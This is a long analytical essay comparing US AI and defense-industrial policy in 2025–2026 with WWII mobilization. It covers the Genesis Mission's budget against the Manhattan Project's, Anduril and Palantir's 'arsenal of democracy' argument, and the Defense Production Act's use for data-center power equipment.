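In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for AI projects in science, most of it for national laboratories, according to Clare Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025). In March 2026 it offered another $293 million for work on 21 of the challenges and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. In July it picked 278 projects, fewer than 6 percent of the submissions.

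More awards followed in October, including $159 million for second-phase projects, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports twelve new second-phase projects. That averages about $13 million each, whereas the Manhattan Project put most of its money into two sites.

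"Super Intelligence" in that title means AI in general, so it does not show that the mission had turned toward AGI. Trump had begun using the term this way a few weeks earlier, as Croxton (2026) explains in *'Super Intelligence'*, and the department followed. Its anniversary fact sheet even describes the 2025 order as an effort to harness "Super Intelligence (SI)," although the order uses the ordinary term.

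The Department of Energy's fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), lists the year's totals as 297 research projects at 369 institutions, with 20 federal agencies taking part. The list of challenges began at 26, above the required 20, and has grown to 33. The department also brought Lux, the mission's first supercomputer, online in less than a year. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) adds that the department has unveiled the platform. These facts do not show whether the platform was working on a real challenge by August 21.

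These figures measure effort, and there are far fewer discoveries to report. The fact sheet describes two of its showcase projects in the future tense. A 32-partner group led by Idaho National Laboratory will apply AI to the design, licensing, construction and operation of nuclear plants. A group led by Brookhaven National Laboratory will simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours. The lack of results is not a failing, since the projects are only months old. Preparing the data may be the slowest part. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that getting existing datasets into a form AI can use still takes "a huge amount of effort."

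Gil's longer-term goals are quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The mission, which Gil calls "a decade-long endeavor," aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years. The Manhattan Project took about three and a half years from Roosevelt's tentative approval to the Trinity test, so it is hard to argue that the Genesis Mission has comparable urgency. It is easier to argue that its ambition is comparable, since commercial fusion alone would be an enormous achievement.

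### The budget beside the Manhattan Project's

Congress has been reluctant to fund the Genesis Mission. The White House asked for $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers rejected the request. In November 2026 Senate appropriators released a draft that would cap funding for Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million. Until a final bill passes, the department must operate at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11.

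Federal agencies have pledged more than $5 billion to the mission, though Congress has not voted that sum for it. Companies have committed $2.5 billion worth of computing time, access to models, and tokens, the units in which AI companies meter the use of their models.

Comparing these amounts with the Manhattan Project's requires adjusting for inflation, since American consumer prices are roughly 18 times what they were in 1945. The whole project cost $2.2 billion to the end of 1946, or about $40 billion in today's money. In 1944, its most expensive year, it cost $939 million, or about $17 billion today.

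| | Today's dollars |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, total to the end of 1946 | about $40 billion |
| Manhattan Project, 1944 only | about $17 billion |
| Genesis Mission, commitments by federal agencies | more than $5 billion |
| Genesis Mission, contributions from companies | $2.5 billion |
| White House request for the AI and quantum office, 2027 | $1.2 billion |
| Senate draft ceiling for Genesis work, 2027 | about $0.47 billion |

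Even counting both the agencies' pledges and the companies' contributions, the mission has less than a fifth of what the Manhattan Project cost. The gap is wider when single years are compared: the bomb program spent about 14 times as much in 1944 as the White House requested for 2027, and about 36 times as much as the Senate draft would allow.

Even this understates the gap, because the American economy and the federal budget are now much larger. The Manhattan Project took 1 percent of federal spending in its peak year. The government now spends around $7 trillion a year, so the same share would be about $70 billion.

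A program can be worthwhile without costing $40 billion, and software for scientists doesn't require plants like those at Oak Ridge and Hanford. But Gil himself told Wilkinson that a shortage of money is keeping the mission from having as large an effect as it should. According to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), he also wants Congress to write the mission into law so that it can survive changes of government.

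The mission also coincides with cuts to other research, and its officials have to defend it in public, which the leaders of the Manhattan Project never had to do. FedScoop set the order's wartime language beside the cancellation of university grants and contracts, and quoted Arati Prabhakar, Kratsios's predecessor, who called the administration's actions an "assault" on research and development. Other reports have accused Gil's office of diverting research funds to Genesis. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Clare Zhang, 2026) reports that he disputes this. If the critics are right, some of what Genesis adds to American science is taken from other American research.

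### The laboratories' descent, and Zhang Zhipeng's objection

The administration's best reason for the comparison is that the Energy Department grew out of the Manhattan Project. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, traces the department from the wartime project through the Atomic Energy Commission and the Energy Research and Development Administration, created in 1974, to its present form in 1977. Trump's order cites the same history, and Wright and Hagerty both appealed to it at Oak Ridge. This history has some practical value, because the department still runs Los Alamos and Oak Ridge and has long experience of combining secret work with open science and of operating some of the world's fastest computers.

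That makes the department a sensible home for a large AI program, whether or not the program resembles the bomb project. Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, thought it did not. He wrote that the analogy between AI and atomic fission "breaks down rather quickly," but that institutions surviving from the Manhattan Project, such as the laboratories, could still help with AI.

The month after the order, the South China Morning Post published a harsher critique by Zhang Zhipeng (2025). *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken* argues that the government has gone from owner to "mere tenant." In the 1940s Washington seized the land, hired the scientists, set the agenda and controlled the patents, and contractors such as DuPont and Chrysler worked to its plan. Under Genesis, Zhang writes, the government waits in line like any other customer for technology it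 does not "own, control or even understand."

Some of the evidence for this is poor. Zhang reads the order as telling the energy secretary to "secure access" to proprietary datasets, in the sense of obtaining it. But "secure" is an adjective in the order, which requires the platform to give its users secure access to several kinds of data, including the government's own. Zhang also counts six appearances of "subject to available appropriations" and concludes that the mission is an unfunded mandate. The count is correct, but such phrases are routine in executive orders because a president cannot appropriate money. The votes in Congress since then are much better evidence for the same conclusion.

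The charge that Washington doesn't understand the technology is unfair to federal laboratories that have built and run supercomputers for decades. The government owns these laboratories, along with a great deal of scientific data that companies would like to use.

Zhang is right, though, about the most capable AI models. The companies own them, and the government pays for access or accepts it as a contribution. The companies are also building much of the hardware. Amazon alone has pledged up to $50 billion for AI and supercomputing infrastructure for government customers, which is more than the Manhattan Project cost in today's dollars.

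How much ownership matters depends on what the models are for. Laboratories buy microscopes without owning the factory, and a scientist using a rented model to look for better magnets can switch suppliers if the price goes up. Ownership matters far more if the model is a weapon or the basis of national power, as Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be. Zhang's objection therefore does limited damage to the Genesis Mission as a science program, but it is a serious problem for Wright's claim that the government has begun a second Manhattan Project, because the government does not control the models at the center of the race.

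### The Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026 Trump announced another AI body, writing, "I am forming the AI Force, much like I did [the] Space Force" (quoted in Klippenstein, *Trump Announces New "AI Force"*, 2026). He had created Space Force as a military branch in 2019, during his first term, and Klippenstein took the announcement as a proposal for another branch. ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026) reported in its headline that Trump was still calling fears about AI a "hoax."

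The body that Trump formally announced on October 4 had a new name and was much less military. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes him describing its job as "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with several cabinet members. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments* says that they report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and that the force will also coordinate with consumers, AI companies and religious groups.

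This time Trump compared AI with the Industrial Revolution and the internet, and said many people think it is bigger than either. A body that coordinates departments has little in common with the Manhattan Engineer District, which had its own plants, budget and commander. It more closely resembles the weak coordinating boards Roosevelt tried before the War Production Board.

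## The case for a new "arsenal of democracy" built by AI weapons firms

The companies that make AI weapons take their lessons from the wartime factories rather than Los Alamos. They argue that the side that can replace its losses wins a long war between great powers, and that the United States no longer can. It buys small numbers of complex, expensive weapons that take years to make, which the industry calls "exquisite." The companies propose weapons that steer themselves with software and are made mostly of ordinary commercial parts. They say a factory could produce tens of thousands of them.

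Anduril and Palantir have done the most to spread the argument. Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, called in 2022 for the country to "reboot the arsenal of democracy." Shyam Sankar, the Palantir executive whose 2024 essay appeared in American Affairs, has since written a manifesto and a book on the subject. He wants AI in weapons and on factory floors now, and has little patience with the race to AGI. In Hudson Institute's *Mobilize* (2026), the transcript of a talk about his book of the same name, he says the inventors of AI have a religious conviction that they are building a god, and he would rather listen to the people who use AI at work.

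### From better weapons to more weapons

Anduril's original appeal was about superior technology and had little to do with mass production. Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the company and an early Palantir employee, gave a short version of it in *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy* (2022), a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine. He wrote that only superior technology could credibly deter war, and complained that a Tesla contained more AI than any American military vehicle. The people he admired from earlier decades were scientists and engineers, such as Alan Turing and John von Neumann.

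Stephens blamed the way the Pentagon buys weapons. The Pentagon writes detailed specifications and pays contractors by the hour, so they have little reason to invent anything. By his figures, defense companies spend 1 to 4 percent of revenue on their own research, compared with 10 to 20 percent at major technology companies. He wanted firms to develop products with their own money and sell them finished, and promised this would save taxpayers billions of dollars.

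By October 2024, when Sankar published his manifesto, *The Defense Reformation*, the emphasis had moved to quantity. He later attached the manifesto to his *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (Sankar, 2025). It has 18 theses, in imitation of Martin Luther, and one concerns stockpiles. Sankar writes that ten weeks of fighting in Ukraine used up ten years of production, which showed that "the rate of production was the actual weapon all along." His Second World War example is Pontiac, a carmaker that had no stock of antiaircraft guns to sell the government but became the leading manufacturer of the 20-millimeter Oerlikon gun and greatly reduced the time needed to make one.

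Sankar attributes the decline to the Pentagon being a monopsony, the only buyer in its market. Defense officials warned at a dinner in 1993 that the country's 51 prime contractors, the firms that deal directly with the Pentagon, would not all survive the coming budget cuts, and five remain. By Sankar's account, companies that specialize in defense received only 6 percent of spending on major weapons before the Berlin Wall fell, and they now receive 86 percent. Most of the other 94 percent went to companies with large civilian businesses, such as Chrysler, which made both cars and missiles. Sankar argues that competition for ordinary customers kept these companies efficient, and that civilian sales helped pay for military research.

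His figures show that commercial companies left the defense business, but not that their departure slowed production. The weapons also became much harder to make, and Anduril itself emphasized this more than the companies' departure in its testimony to Congress.

### Munitions, Teslas and the B-24

Christian Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer and a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, testified on December 5, 2024, at "Rebuilding the Arsenal of Democracy," a hearing held by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. *Opening Statement of Christian Brose* (2024) cites years of war games in which the United States runs out of critical munitions in less than a week of war with China.

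He supported this with the Pentagon's own purchasing plans. For fiscal 2023 it planned to produce 22 tanks and one or two submarines. For fiscal 2024 it asked for these missiles:

| Missile | Number requested |
|---|---|
| Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile, extended range (JASSM-ER) | 550 |
| Standard Missile 6 | 125 |
| Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile | 118 |
| Standard Missile 3 | 39 |
| Tomahawk cruise missile | 34 |

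Brose cited Tesla to show that output can grow much faster than experts expect. In 2013 Wall Street analysts thought it absurd that the company might need to sell 321,000 cars in 2020. It made about 500,000 that year, a 23-fold increase in seven years. He said a single Tesla factory makes 4,000 to 5,000 vehicles a week at $37,000 each, while the United States makes 525 JASSM-ER missiles a year at $1.35 million each. Brose doubted that a missile should be so much harder to produce than a self-driving car.

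The comparison is weaker than it sounds. Tesla can spread the cost of a factory across hundreds of thousands of customers, while the JASSM-ER's main buyer asks for a few hundred missiles a year, so the price is high partly because the orders are small. The missile also has to be able to get through Chinese air defenses, a requirement that a car doesn't have. Seven years is also slow given the date that worried the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar. He was concerned about 2027, the year by which Xi Jinping wants the Chinese military ready to act against Taiwan, but a seven-year expansion that began on the day of the hearing would end in late 2031.

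Brose was more persuasive about the limits of the wartime comparison. Ford could build B-24 bombers at Willow Run (a plant with a much rockier record than its reputation) because those aircraft had a lot in common with commercial products. Ford's plant in Detroit today, he said, could never produce the B-21, the Air Force's new stealth bomber. Even Second World War levels of will and money would not quickly raise the output of such weapons. After Ukrainian soldiers used up the American inventory of Stinger antiaircraft missiles in several months, replacements were expected to take two to three years, and producing them required bringing workers out of retirement.

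Even a determined government could not simply convert the car factories as it did in 1942, so Brose proposes changing the weapons until something like that conversion becomes possible again. Anduril's Fury, an autonomous fighter aircraft, has a commercial engine, simplified landing gear and mechanical fasteners that workers can fit without special training. For an experimental Air Force vehicle, the company casts the fuel tank by a process common in making large toys. It presses the airframe the way manufacturers make fiberglass bathtubs, so that a bathtub company could join the supply chain.

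Software is supposed to allow some of the savings. Traditional air defense relies on a few very good sensors because the military has few trained people to operate them. Anduril's Lattice software combines sensor data automatically, so a network can use many cheaper, less capable sensors.

Brose's case has a gap because recent wars had tested different weapons from the ones he wanted to sell. The war in Ukraine had shown what small, short-range drones could do, but Brose himself said that these would not be enough in the Pacific, where distances are far greater. He wanted a few thousand large robotic ships and submarines and tens of thousands of autonomous aircraft and spacecraft. The fighting in Ukraine provides much less evidence about whether cheap weapons of that kind would survive and work.

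Commercial factories can't supply everything. Missiles need both explosives and propellants, but Anduril's planned factory, Arsenal-1, would leave out these "energetics," which need separate handling.

### The committee and the other witnesses

*Rebuilding the Arsenal of Democracy* (2024), an official transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, shows broad agreement between the parties. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, brought charts of American defense spending and production since before the Second World War. He said the country's industrial weakness had "invited Pearl Harbor," and that the same pattern came before the wars in Korea and Vietnam. He concluded that the country must invest before a conflict begins.

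The advice may be sound, but Pearl Harbor is poor evidence for it, because Japan attacked even though American munitions output had already risen sharply by 1941.

William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, was more interested in how the wartime factories innovated, which he credited to tight deadlines and close ties between military and commercial industry. Before the war the government had relied on its own arsenals, and Greenwalt said today's contractors had become privately run versions of them. He told the committee that this model "was inadequate in 1939." He said deciding on a weapons program and getting it under contract took less than a year in the 1950s and takes closer to nine years now.

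Greenwalt also offered a simpler reason for the small missile orders. He said the munitions budget had for decades been a "bill payer" for other programs, and that taking this money had badly weakened the smaller suppliers. If so, a steady budget would achieve some of what Brose wanted from new designs. Greenwalt asked for long-term funding, advance purchase commitments, less regulation and government help with companies' liability.

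Both men blamed Robert McNamara, the defense secretary from 1961, for centralizing the Pentagon's planning. Brose said trying to repair the system felt like trying to "optimize Soviet communism," and Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, said "Amen" to "capitalism over central planning." These remarks were odd at a hearing with that title, since a government board allocated the metal for the original arsenal of democracy.

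Halimah Najieb-Locke, who oversaw the resilience of the defense industry at the Pentagon until that May, put less of the blame on rules. She said the government had too few procurement officers who understood the flexible powers Congress had already given them. Most suppliers need commercial orders to stay in business, so she wanted the Pentagon to make purchase commitments that a small manufacturer could use to get a bank loan.

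Krishnamoorthi and Najieb-Locke also discussed a supply weakness that better weapon design would only partly fix. More than 90 percent of key American weapon systems contain metal castings or forgings, and China makes over five times as many castings as the United States. Two days before the hearing, China had banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which go into infrared systems and ammunition. The nearest wartime parallel is rubber. After Japan seized the plantations of Southeast Asia, the United States had to learn to make rubber synthetically.

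Several speakers wanted allies to help, which reverses Roosevelt's plan to arm other countries. Members and witnesses discussed getting ships from South Korea and icebreakers from Finland.

### Sankar's use of William Knudsen

*Mobilize*, which Sankar wrote with his Palantir colleague Madeline Hart, came out in March 2026. *Wake-Up Call for a Sleeping Giant*, a friendly review in the Washington Free Beacon, describes the book's heroes as mavericks who fought the military bureaucracy. One is Andrew Higgins, who struggled for years with the navy's Bureau of Ships before his company made the landing craft for D-Day. Palantir tells a similar story about itself, having sued the army in 2016 to win a contract.

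At the Hudson Institute, Sankar said that the United States built 154 kinds of airframe during the Second World War and that probably only ten of them mattered, but nobody knew in advance which ten. He takes this as a reason to pay for many competing designs and accept that most will not matter.

The lesson has made Sankar's program more expensive. He said he had been wrong to argue that the Pentagon needed no more money, and he now considers a $1.5 trillion defense budget roughly right. Stephens, by contrast, promised savings in 2022. Sankar has also softened his position on stockpiles, which the manifesto called irrelevant. At Hudson, during the American war with Iran, he said the country might have eight days of weapons for a fight with China and needed 800, as well as the ability to replace them.

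Sankar told the story of William Knudsen two months later in *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar on Heretics, AI Weapons, and Rebuilding the Arsenal* (2026), a podcast episode hosted by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. Knudsen was a Danish immigrant who perfected mass production at Ford and rose to number two at General Motors before Roosevelt recruited him to organize war production. Sankar says building and retooling the factories took about 18 months, though Americans imagine that they "flipped a switch" and turned car plants into weapons plants. Lend-Lease let the country start this work while others did the fighting. He thinks arming Ukraine should have given the United States the same head start.

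Roosevelt recruited Knudsen in 1940, as Publishers Weekly's review of *Freedom's Forge*, Arthur Herman's book about wartime business, says. Knudsen joined the advisory commission that Roosevelt revived at the end of May, when the German army was already overrunning France. So Roosevelt was reacting to a disaster, as Aschenbrenner says Washington usually does. Sankar, however, says that Roosevelt worked out in 1938 and 1939 how to bring in Knudsen, well ahead of public opinion. Jenkins's *The Business of American Military Deterrence*, an article based on an interview with Sankar, puts the recruitment in late 1939.

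The 18 months are still correct with the corrected date, since they run from Knudsen's appointment almost to Pearl Harbor. But they cover only the beginning of war production, and most of the weapons came after January 1942, when the War Production Board replaced the agency Knudsen led. Anyone who wants a new Knudsen should say whether they also want a similar board. The historian Susannah Glickman is among the critics of the industry's version of these years.

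Sankar's best comparison may be the one least flattering to the United States. He describes wartime Germany as a country of superior engineers who made small quantities of exquisite weapons and lost to an enemy that could produce more. He says the United States now resembles wartime Germany, while China resembles the wartime United States.

If that is right, faster purchasing alone can't close the gap, and Sankar relies on AI to close much of what remains. He wants it to make American workers 50 times as productive as workers anywhere else, though he calls this a "directional ambition." His example is a parts manufacturer that used AI to cut production planning from weeks to minutes and then had enough work to hire a third shift. That is a real gain for one company, but far from a 50-fold increase across American industry.

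### Hegseth's changes and the promised factories

The companies have got much of what they asked for since Trump returned to office in 2025. According to *The rise of the military-technology complex*, a July 2026 investigation by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Trump issued a series of executive orders within months to speed up the military's adoption of AI and simplify its purchasing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants an "'AI-first' warfighting force." He also uses wartime language about the Pentagon's bureaucracy, promising an "unrelenting onslaught" on its way of doing business. The administration has also revived the name Department of War, after the department that Henry Stimson ran in the 1940s.

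Hegseth abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the process that set detailed requirements before the Pentagon could buy or build a weapon. Stephens and Brose had both complained about such requirements. Congress gave Pentagon buyers responsibility for portfolios of related projects instead of single programs, which makes it easier to move money from a failing project to a promising one.

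A 2025 directive from Hegseth also made "other transaction" agreements a preferred way to buy software. NASA first used these agreements in the 1950s. They are exempt from the standard contracting rules, so the two sides can negotiate almost everything, including who owns the data. Since 2016, a company whose prototype succeeds under such an agreement has been able to move into production without another competition. Their use was growing well before Hegseth arrived, from about 1,700 Pentagon awards in 2019 to 7,400, worth $18 billion, in 2024.

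Hegseth defended the changes in a speech at the National War College in November 2025. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. He meant that the Pentagon will buy some things that fail so that troops are less likely to go without something they need. Roosevelt's officials accepted the same risk, but their weapons' failures showed up quickly in battle.

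The AI side of the policy has moved quickly. The Pentagon made Palantir's Maven system, which analyzes battlefields and recognizes targets, a permanent program with long-term funding. In the spring of 2026, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceX and others signed agreements to make their AI available on classified networks.

Factories take longer to build. In December 2024 Brose promised that Arsenal-1 would have up to 5 million square feet of capacity, employ more than 1,500 workers and be able to make tens of thousands of autonomous vehicles and weapons a year. He set no opening date, though he wanted large-scale deliveries within the decade. By May 2026 Anduril had new missile contracts with the Pentagon, but contracts don't show how much it has produced. The Bulletin's account of the boom covers contracts and investment but gives no output figures for Arsenal-1 or the other new plants. The Bulletin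 considers it too early to judge the broader effect of the policy changes.

Sankar's remarks at Hudson that March suggest that the country still had far to go. His host, Walter Russell Mead, said the United States was struggling to reach a target of 10,000 drones for a possible conflict over Taiwan. Sankar hoped it would not struggle for much longer and said Ukraine would make six million drones that year. He thought the reforms had set the right conditions, but said "none of this is fully realized."

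Anduril's products have also had setbacks. Madeline Hart, Sankar's co-author, defended the company's "failed" drone tests in a December 2025 article. According to the summary on her Free Press page, she argues that critics ignore America's long history of destroying hardware to build better weapons. Her point about testing is fair, but the same history could be used to excuse almost any failure, so deliveries are a better guide to whether the approach works.

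### Who profits

One objection is that these companies would profit greatly from the policy they recommend. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, which campaigns for domestic producers, wrote that the testimony at the 2024 hearing "might have defense contractors salivating." In *18 Ways To Leave Your Lover*, Shoebridge (2024) found Sankar's diagnosis compelling but noted that Sankar had "a dog in the fight."

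The Bulletin supported the objection with figures on nine AI companies that had recent Pentagon awards or large stakes in companies with such awards. The Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion for work with the nine in the last fiscal year. Between 2022 and 2024, the companies and their employees increased their campaign contributions to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60 percent. The companies' spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade.

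These are still small sums for the industry. The $5.8 billion is about 0.6 percent of a Pentagon budget of nearly $1 trillion, while the five largest traditional contractors receive about a third of the department's annual contract spending. The Bulletin reports that those five also spend far more on political influence, in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Money alone does not explain why the older contractors have not won the argument over exquisite weapons.

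Government jobs may matter more than donations. Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the army, came from Anduril. Sankar became a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve in 2025 while remaining at Palantir. The wartime precedent is mixed, since Tassava partly blames executives borrowed from industry for the weakness of Roosevelt's early agencies.

The companies' best reply is that they are risking their own money. Brose said that Anduril was not waiting for the government and would eventually put hundreds of millions of dollars into Arsenal-1. In his manifesto, Sankar demands "risk capital, not taxpayer capital," and objects to the rules that let traditional contractors charge the government for failed research. This approach does differ from a cost-plus contract, under which the government covers a company's costs and adds a fee, so taxpayers pay for the company's mistakes. If Anduril builds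 a factory and nobody wants the weapons, its investors lose money.

But the investors are betting on government orders. Brose expects the United States and its allies to invest in later Arsenals, and the incentives Greenwalt lists would move some of the risk back to taxpayers through advance purchases and shared liability. Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University who studies the defense technology boom, told the Bulletin that many of the startups will fail while public funding keeps growing.

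The companies' self-interest doesn't make them wrong about munitions, and Brose's figures came from the Pentagon's own plans. The better reason for caution is that the companies favor other transaction agreements, which make it harder to find out whether they deliver. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Obama and encouraged these agreements in some cases, warns that they can also hide sweetheart deals and make contractors hard to hold to account. In 2021 and 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department did not know how many of these agreements it had, what they were worth or which had moved from prototype to production. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in September 2025 that the data were still poor. The public does not receive the list of agreements that Congress gets every year.

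## The case for wartime-style mobilization of chips, electricity and AI companies

The AI industry cannot get chips, electrical transformers and electricity as fast as it wants them. Advocates of mobilization want the government to deal with these shortages somewhat as it dealt with shortages in the Second World War. They make three proposals. The mildest would help companies build data centers through faster permits, federal land and new power plants. A stronger one would compel suppliers to serve data centers first, and perhaps impose obligations on the AI companies too. The last would supply American AI to allies, much as Lend-Lease supplied them with arms.

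The industry's best-known requests hardly mention the war. In March 2025, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, sent the White House 15 pages of proposals for its AI Action Plan. The proposals describe a race against the Chinese Communist Party but never mention the Second World War, and they use the highways act of 1956 as their model for building infrastructure. On May 8, 2025, executives of OpenAI, AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. *Winning the AI Race*, by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), mentions the war only to say when the American system of research funding began.

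A few texts come closer to a comparison with wartime mobilization. The USCC's 2024 recommendation called for both a program like the Manhattan Project and top-priority defense ratings. Built In's opinion piece *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?* (2026) compares the government's dispute with Anthropic to earlier ones over railroads in wartime and steel during industrial mobilization, though it does not say which war. *The Compute Coalition* (2026), which Winter-Levy wrote with two colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, calls the data center boom "one of the largest peacetime industrial mobilizations in history."

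The legal connection to the war is much stronger. OpenAI asked the government to use the Defense Production Act, which descends from the statutes that gave Roosevelt control over war production.

### Clearing the way

Smith told the senators that federal permits often involve several agencies and unpredictable reviews lasting years, and he asked for fixed timelines and a single lead agency. He thought the biggest obstacle might be a shortage of skilled workers, and estimated that the country would need half a million new electricians over the next decade. Lehane complained that transmission lines can take ten years or more, and proposed "AI Economic Zones" where projects might get a national security waiver from environmental review.

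The Trump administration has adopted much of this program. The White House's executive order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) told agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and their power equipment, and to make federal land available. The AI Action Plan came out the same day, and its main precedent is the space race.

In 2026, opinion writers began to defend data centers as factories. In *Stop calling it the cloud. It's a factory*, Sracic (2026) compares them to steel mills. In *What If Factories Had Gotten the Data-Center Treatment?*, Lowry (2026) points out that some of the people who want to bring back manufacturing object to industrial-scale computing. He argues that the country would almost certainly never have built its factories under today's standards.

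Lowry compares data centers to early twentieth-century factories, not war plants, and his main example weakens his case. Ford's River Rouge complex employed about 100,000 people at its peak. A finished data center employs a tiny fraction of that, so its neighbors get much less in return for the noise and the power lines.

Faster permitting doesn't need a wartime precedent, because parts of the United States already have it. The Carnegie Endowment paper reports that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, got its first permit for on-site gas turbines within two weeks of applying. The Texas grid connects new power plants in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country. It does this by letting plants connect before all transmission upgrades are complete, then limiting their output when the lines are full.

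### How the Defense Production Act works

Eleven days after Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt signed the First War Powers Act, which let him reorganize the executive branch almost at will. According to the defense site War on the Rocks, the Second War Powers Act of March 27, 1942, allowed him to allocate materials, put military deliveries first and force companies to accept contracts.

Much of this authority lapsed at the end of the war. Congress revived it in September 1950, after North Korea invaded South Korea, by passing the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service's history of the law, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, lists rationing, requisition of property and ceilings on wages and prices among its original powers. Most of those powers no longer exist. Marine Corps University's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* describes how price control and seizure disappeared.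 The three parts of the law still in force are Title I on priorities, Title III on finance and Title VII on information and other matters.

OpenAI wanted the government to use Title I, which works like this:

1. A federal agency, or a company with an agency's authorization, places an order and attaches a rating, either DO or the higher DX.
2. The supplier normally has to accept the order.
3. The supplier moves it ahead of unrated orders as far as necessary to deliver on time. A DX order also goes ahead of DO orders.
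4. The supplier puts the same rating on the parts it buys for the job, so the priority passes down the supply chain.
5. Customers who now have to wait longer cannot collect damages, because the act protects suppliers that comply.

Suppose a factory makes one large transformer a month and has four orders. The last is for a data center, which gets a DO rating and a February delivery date:

| Month | Original queue | Queue after the rating |
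|---|---|---|
| January | Electric utility | Electric utility |
| February | Hospital | Data center |
| March | Steel mill | Hospital |
| April | Data center | Steel mill |

The factory still makes four transformers. The data center gains two months, and the hospital and the steel mill lose one month each.

Ratings also lose value when too many customers have them. In 1942 officials issued more high ratings than the supply of materials could satisfy, which is one reason the War Production Board turned to allocating metal directly. The USCC's proposal to give a DX rating to items throughout the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" would risk the same result, since thousands of orders would share the top rating.

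Title III can increase supply, but it requires money from a special Treasury account that Congress fills, as The Conference Board explains. The law firm Pillsbury lists grants, loans and purchase commitments (which Najieb-Locke wanted for small manufacturers) among the available tools. Before using them, the president must normally find that the product is essential to national defense and that industry will not provide it in time.

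Title VII lets officials survey an industry to find weaknesses. It also allows competitors to make voluntary agreements that might otherwise break antitrust law.

The act also has practical limits. Nadia Schadlow of the Hudson Institute found that the Pentagon offices that run it are often understaffed and lack the expertise to judge many projects. Congress also has to keep renewing the law. The phrase "national defense" limits a president much less, because the statute defines it to include energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have used this ever wider definition to subsidize industries they favor.

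### Using the act for AI, from reports to transformers

The first major use of the Defense Production Act for AI relied on its mildest power, which is to collect information from companies. In an October 2023 executive order, President Joe Biden used it to require reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than any known model had used. They had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model weights and what their safety tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. Biden did not order anyone to build a model or hand one over. Some Republicans still objected to regulating software under a law meant for military production, and Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

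Joel Dodge proposed using the act to build a public cloud. His 2024 proposal, listed in Vanderbilt University's *Civilian Mobilization Under the Defense Production Act*, explained how the government could acquire the chips and other equipment. The plan would use wartime powers to create an alternative to the big cloud companies, whereas OpenAI's request would speed up the construction of private data centers.

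OpenAI asked for "rated orders" on gas and steam turbines, high-voltage transformers and switchgear for data centers. A year later, the Trump administration acted on some of the same shortages. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* reports that a March 2026 executive order gave the Energy Department authority over contracts for energy needs under Title I of the Defense Production Act. On April 20, Trump issued five determinations under Title III of the act, on the electric grid, large energy projects, natural gas, coal and petroleum.

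The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) on the electric grid covers transformers, circuit breakers and transmission lines, but doesn't mention AI or data centers. In it, Trump made each finding the law requires and then, citing a national energy emergency, waived the requirement to make them. He authorized purchases and financing that could eventually produce more transformers for everyone, which is a better remedy for a shortage than moving some buyers ahead of others.

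Funding for the Defense Production Act was less certain. The Federation of American Scientists could find only the remainder of a $1 billion appropriation, part of which the Pentagon may already have committed to a deal with the mining company MP Materials. The Pentagon had requested $30.4 billion for the act in fiscal 2027, nearly 100 times the 2026 amount, but $30 billion of that depended on a budget bill Congress had not passed. *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that by October the Energy Department was using some of the act's money to get more capacity out of the existing grid, as a Biden-era infrastructure grant was running out.

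The Carnegie Endowment paper supports help for component makers where lack of investment is the problem, but warns that priority orders "risk misfiring" in such a fast-moving field. Officials would have to guess several years ahead which equipment data centers will need, whereas the War Production Board knew what materials went into a tank.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

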